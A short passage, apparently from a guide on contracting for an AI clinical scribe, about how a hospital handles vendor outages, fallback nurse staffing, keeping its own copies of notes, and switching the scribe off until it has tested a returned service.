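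A penalty for downtime can compensate the hospital for lost money, but the hospital needs a nurse to read the triage inbox while the system is down. The hospital still controls how quickly it notices the outage, who declares the downtime and whether the fallback has enough staff. It can also keep its own copies of the notes and recordings.

The vendor may also decide when the service returns, possibly with a different model or a new filter. The hospital should set its own switch to "off" as soon as it learns of an upstream suspension. Otherwise the scribe could start drafting again in every clinic before anyone at the hospital has tested it.
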